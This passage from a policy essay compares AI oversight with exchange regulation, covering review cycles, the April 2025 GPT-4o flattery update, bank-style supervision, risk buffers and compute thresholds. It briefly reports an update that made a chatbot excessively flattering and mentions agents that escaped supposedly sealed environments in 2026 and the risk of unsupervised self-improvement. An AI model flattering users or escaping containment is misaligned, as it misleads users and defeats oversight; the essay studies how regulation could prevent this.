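Reviewers at an exchange can compare its policies with recognised technology standards, but AI has fewer of these. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that many AI safety practices are still at an early stage. It recommends that regulators start with broad principles and close oversight, then write more specific rules as they learn. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are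 getting harder to measure.

Competent reviewers can also disagree about the same model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Reviewers can do much of a yearly review without making such judgements. They can check who is able to change a model's instructions, whether the developer ran every test it had promised, and whether anyone fixed the problems from the previous year. Many of the SEC's findings at exchanges and clearinghouses concerned ordinary lapses of this kind, and the unauthorised change to Grok in May 2025 was another.

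A yearly review is suitable for a company's controls, but its models should be assessed after major changes, which can happen several times a year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. The SEC presumes that a company following industry standards has reasonable policies. AI regulators should not do the same until credible standards exist, because developers could otherwise write the standards that protect them.

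### The GPT-4o update under exchange rules

In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The table compares OpenAI's timeline with the duties it would have had if Regulation SCI had applied to ChatGPT and OpenAI's published guidelines had counted as its own rules.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | What the exchange rules would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Tested the update, but not specifically for flattery | Tests, and a plan for detecting breaches of the guidelines |
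| Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April | Released the update without announcing it | Nothing more, since the rules allow a fast release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was wrong and changed the instructions | Immediate notice to the regulator, prompt notice to users, and a test of the new instructions |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version | Written notice within 24 hours of Sunday's conclusion |
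| Tuesday 29 April | Published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) | Updates as new facts emerged |
| Friday 2 May | Published a fuller account | A final report by 9 May, if the investigation closed that day |

The biggest improvement would probably have come before the update launched. OpenAI's guidelines explicitly discouraged flattery, so anyone who compared them with the list of launch tests would have noticed that none covered flattery. The company was already researching related problems but had not added that work to its launch process. Even with a test, the update might have passed, because someone would have had to decide how much flattery was too much.

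Regulation SCI would not have stopped the launch over the expert testers' doubts, because it requires tests but does not specify which results must block a release. OpenAI had safety tests that could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. It has since set a stricter standard than Regulation SCI by promising to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason not to launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

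The regulator might not have known that the update was coming. If OpenAI had planned the update by January, it could have appeared in the quarterly report due on 30 January. Otherwise, it would have appeared in the report due on 30 April, after the rollback. OpenAI might also have left it out of both reports, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle and might not have classified it as material.

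Users would have received a notice on Sunday or Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to a copy of OpenAI's first explanation on Longterm Wiki, so the mailing would have been large. The notice could have advised anyone who had asked ChatGPT about their health or a major decision since Thursday to check the answer elsewhere. The rollback could not give users that warning. But no procedure would have let OpenAI estimate users' losses, as an exchange does in its final report, because the company could not see what people did with ChatGPT's advice.

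Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first explanation thin but compared the later, fuller one to a good outage report. Regulation SCI would have required a detailed report but kept it confidential. The public learned more from OpenAI's voluntary account than it learns about most exchange failures.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An exchange's rules specify which of two orders must trade first, so an inspector can replay the orders and prove that the software made a mistake. But a developer's guidelines may ask a model to be honest and kind, and two careful readers can disagree about whether an answer was both. The duty to follow one's own rules carries over best to requirements that people can check, such as an agent's permissions or a ban on certain content. For tone, reviewers could grade answers from the old and new versions of a model without knowing which was which, and so detect a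 decline without a complete definition of good behaviour.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest requiring developers to publish, and keep up to date, a document on the intended behaviour of every model or system they offer to the public. A regulator could also list the subjects the document must cover, so that developers could not comply while leaving those subjects out.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with suitable computers run the models. After that, no single operator can restore an earlier version, add a filter or notify every user. Most exchange duties depend on such an operator. Companies that host the models for customers could take on some of those duties, but regulators mostly cannot reach private users. Testing before publication matters more because the developer cannot take the weights back.

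Unlike exchange software, AI models can also do serious harm before release, as the escaped agents did, and some risks do not depend on a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that guards a powerful training method so badly that a foreign adversary steals it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses the need to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. Such self-improvement could also happen entirely inside a company. Duties on security, monitoring and notice therefore have to cover internal systems from the moment a model is given tools or access to the developer's network.

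### Continuous supervision

Through notices and yearly reviews, a regulator sees what a developer is doing only occasionally. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes that governments supervise developers as they do banks. Officials would read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings, then use their judgement to decide whether to offer informal advice, require changes, delay a release or revoke a licence. Lawmakers would create these powers by banning an activity, such as training a model with more than a certain amount of computation, unless the developer accepted supervision.

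In Wills's view, this suits a field in which the risks are uncertain and fixed rules soon go out of date. Officials could build expertise without imposing rigid requirements too early, and would learn about new capabilities before the public did. Other supporters stress that supervision should be continuous, with a permanent team for each company, because safety can deteriorate quickly between scheduled inspections. This is expensive but feasible for a small industry. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest US bank groups. The same staffing for six AI developers would require 90 to 120 people.

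Wills lists several risks of broad discretion. Officials may act arbitrarily, obstruct useful innovation or become too deferential to companies that could offer them much higher pay. Their access to secrets would also make them a target for hackers. Wills's full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only where no other approach can achieve the goal and the goal is important enough to justify the discretion. Regulators can reduce the risk of deference by rotating staff between companies and making them wait before taking industry jobs, though neither measure closes the pay gap.

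Written duties like those for exchanges would also leave officials less room for favouritism and give developers the fair notice that critics said was missing from the CFTC's 2024 cases.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a voluntary version of supervision. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for the evaluators, such as not owning shares in the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

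The first results show another limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. A government supervisor would probably keep much of the same evidence secret, as the SEC does with exchanges' failure reports, but unlike METR it could act on that evidence.

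### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan want legal duties to depend mainly on who the developer is. In their example, a law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They compare such companies with banks rather than drug makers. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, and a deployed AI system can change just as quickly.

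Regulation SCI works roughly this way. It first identifies an institution, then sets duties for each of its systems according to what the system does. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have AI companies report at regular intervals on important new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model they were training, storing or running. Companies would also have to report major decisions between those regular reports, whether or not anyone called the result a new model. These reports would resemble an exchange's quarterly reports on system changes but would reveal more about unreleased systems.

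A company might try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. They admit they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to cheap models from many small developers, although they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Even then, they argue, the leading companies would pose distinctive risks that justified separate rules. That is probably right, but a spending threshold would not be enough by itself.

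### Safety buffers modelled on bank capital

Bank regulators require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital, which absorbs losses. Mehta proposes a similar system for AI models that developers use internally. Riskier models would need larger "buffers", meaning more testing, more time, independent audits and tighter restrictions.

The main risk score is C × A × R. C is the effective computation used to train the model. A measures its autonomy and R its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. A model with a C of 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.1 has a score of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the developer connects it to many more internal systems and its reach rises to 0.6, the score rises sixfold, although the weights have not changed. A threshold based only on training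 would not capture this increase.

Another measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. It gives more weight to independent testers and to those with deeper access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 100 hours with full access to the model's internals count as much as 500 hours of ordinary use by equally independent testers. A government office would combine figures from all developers and look for shared problems, such as one attack that works on several companies' models. Requirements would tighten when abilities advanced quickly across the industry and relax when progress slowed.

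Companies would have an incentive to manipulate the scores. Banks have manipulated their own risk estimates by choosing favourable assumptions, and international rules now stop those estimates from falling below 72.5 percent of the standard calculation. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables and outside audits for AI.

The formula has weaknesses that audits would not fix. A model in a sealed test environment has a reach close to zero, but the agents that escaped in 2026 were in environments that people wrongly believed were sealed. Mehta would set a minimum reach for highly capable models, which helps only if the minimum is high enough. Because reach is relative, no model's score would change if every developer doubled its models' reach, so the scores would not reflect one kind of industry-wide build-up that the system is supposed to detect.

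Mehta acknowledges that AI has no balance sheet to audit and no equivalent of a central bank that can rescue the system after a failure. Mehta also considers the objection that the paper's scores might create a false impression of rigour, and answers that the scores should first be tested in pilot exercises. The duties placed on exchanges depend much less on untested numbers. For example, an inspector can check whether a developer sent a notice on time without knowing how dangerous its model was.

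### Market share, dependence or training computation

Regulation SCI uses market share to decide which alternative trading systems to cover. An AI regulator could measure share by users, revenue or requests, but each would produce a different ranking, and private copies of open models would be hard to count. Dependence is a better basis for duties on capacity, backups and outages, because it reflects which important tasks would stop if a provider failed and how long a substitute would take. The EU already considers dependence when it designates critical suppliers to financial firms. Other industries would first need registers like those in finance, which record who uses which supplier.

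Neither measure detects a dangerous model that has no customers yet. To identify such models, laws mostly use the amount of computation in training, which a developer can estimate before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends this measure as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and recommends that regulators update it and add other measures over time.

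Computation has become a weaker guide to what models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It was almost certainly below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the bill that California's governor vetoed that year. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that total computation will become a worse guide as developers devote more of it to teaching models to reason.

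In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, saw this as bad news for plans that rely on monitoring computation, though a reply pointed out that the largest models might still have used more. California's current law covers only models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it may leave out some of the most capable models of 2026. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, but Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028, and few regulators could examine that many closely.

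Developers are discussing an alternative called pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use it, along with other measurements, to set limits they would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects the result of the first stage rather than the effort, so a limit based on it would still apply to a model trained by a more efficient method. But as Kaplan notes, it does not measure what models learn in the later stage, such as how to solve scientific problems and write code.

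Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. The SEC accepted this for trading venues because a venue with less trading could do less harm. That reasoning does not apply to computation, since a developer can stay under the limit by training more efficiently and still produce an equally dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a threshold based directly on dangerous abilities would discourage developers from looking for those abilities. A low computation threshold that required only a basic outside assessment would partly avoid this problem, because developers could not escape the assessment by choosing not to look.

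The burden on small developers depends on which duties the threshold triggers. The SEC estimates that the main recurring paperwork costs an exchange about $872,000 a year. That is less than 0.1 percent of a developer's annual budget if the budget is $1 billion, but 17 percent if it is $5 million. Mehta warns that such costs can protect large companies from competition, and suggests lighter requirements and free compliance tools for small ones. Small developers could reasonably be exempt from capacity tests, industry-wide exercises and quarterly reports. Exempting them from everything would be riskier, because a small team can also release a dangerous model. The duties to report a serious danger and to be able to stop a model cost relatively little, so they could apply to every developer whose model the first assessment found dangerous.

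Regulation SCI gives a trading venue six months to comply after it first crosses the volume threshold. A similar delay would be reasonable for an AI company that many customers have come to depend on, but too long for a dangerous model, which the developer might release and replace within six months.
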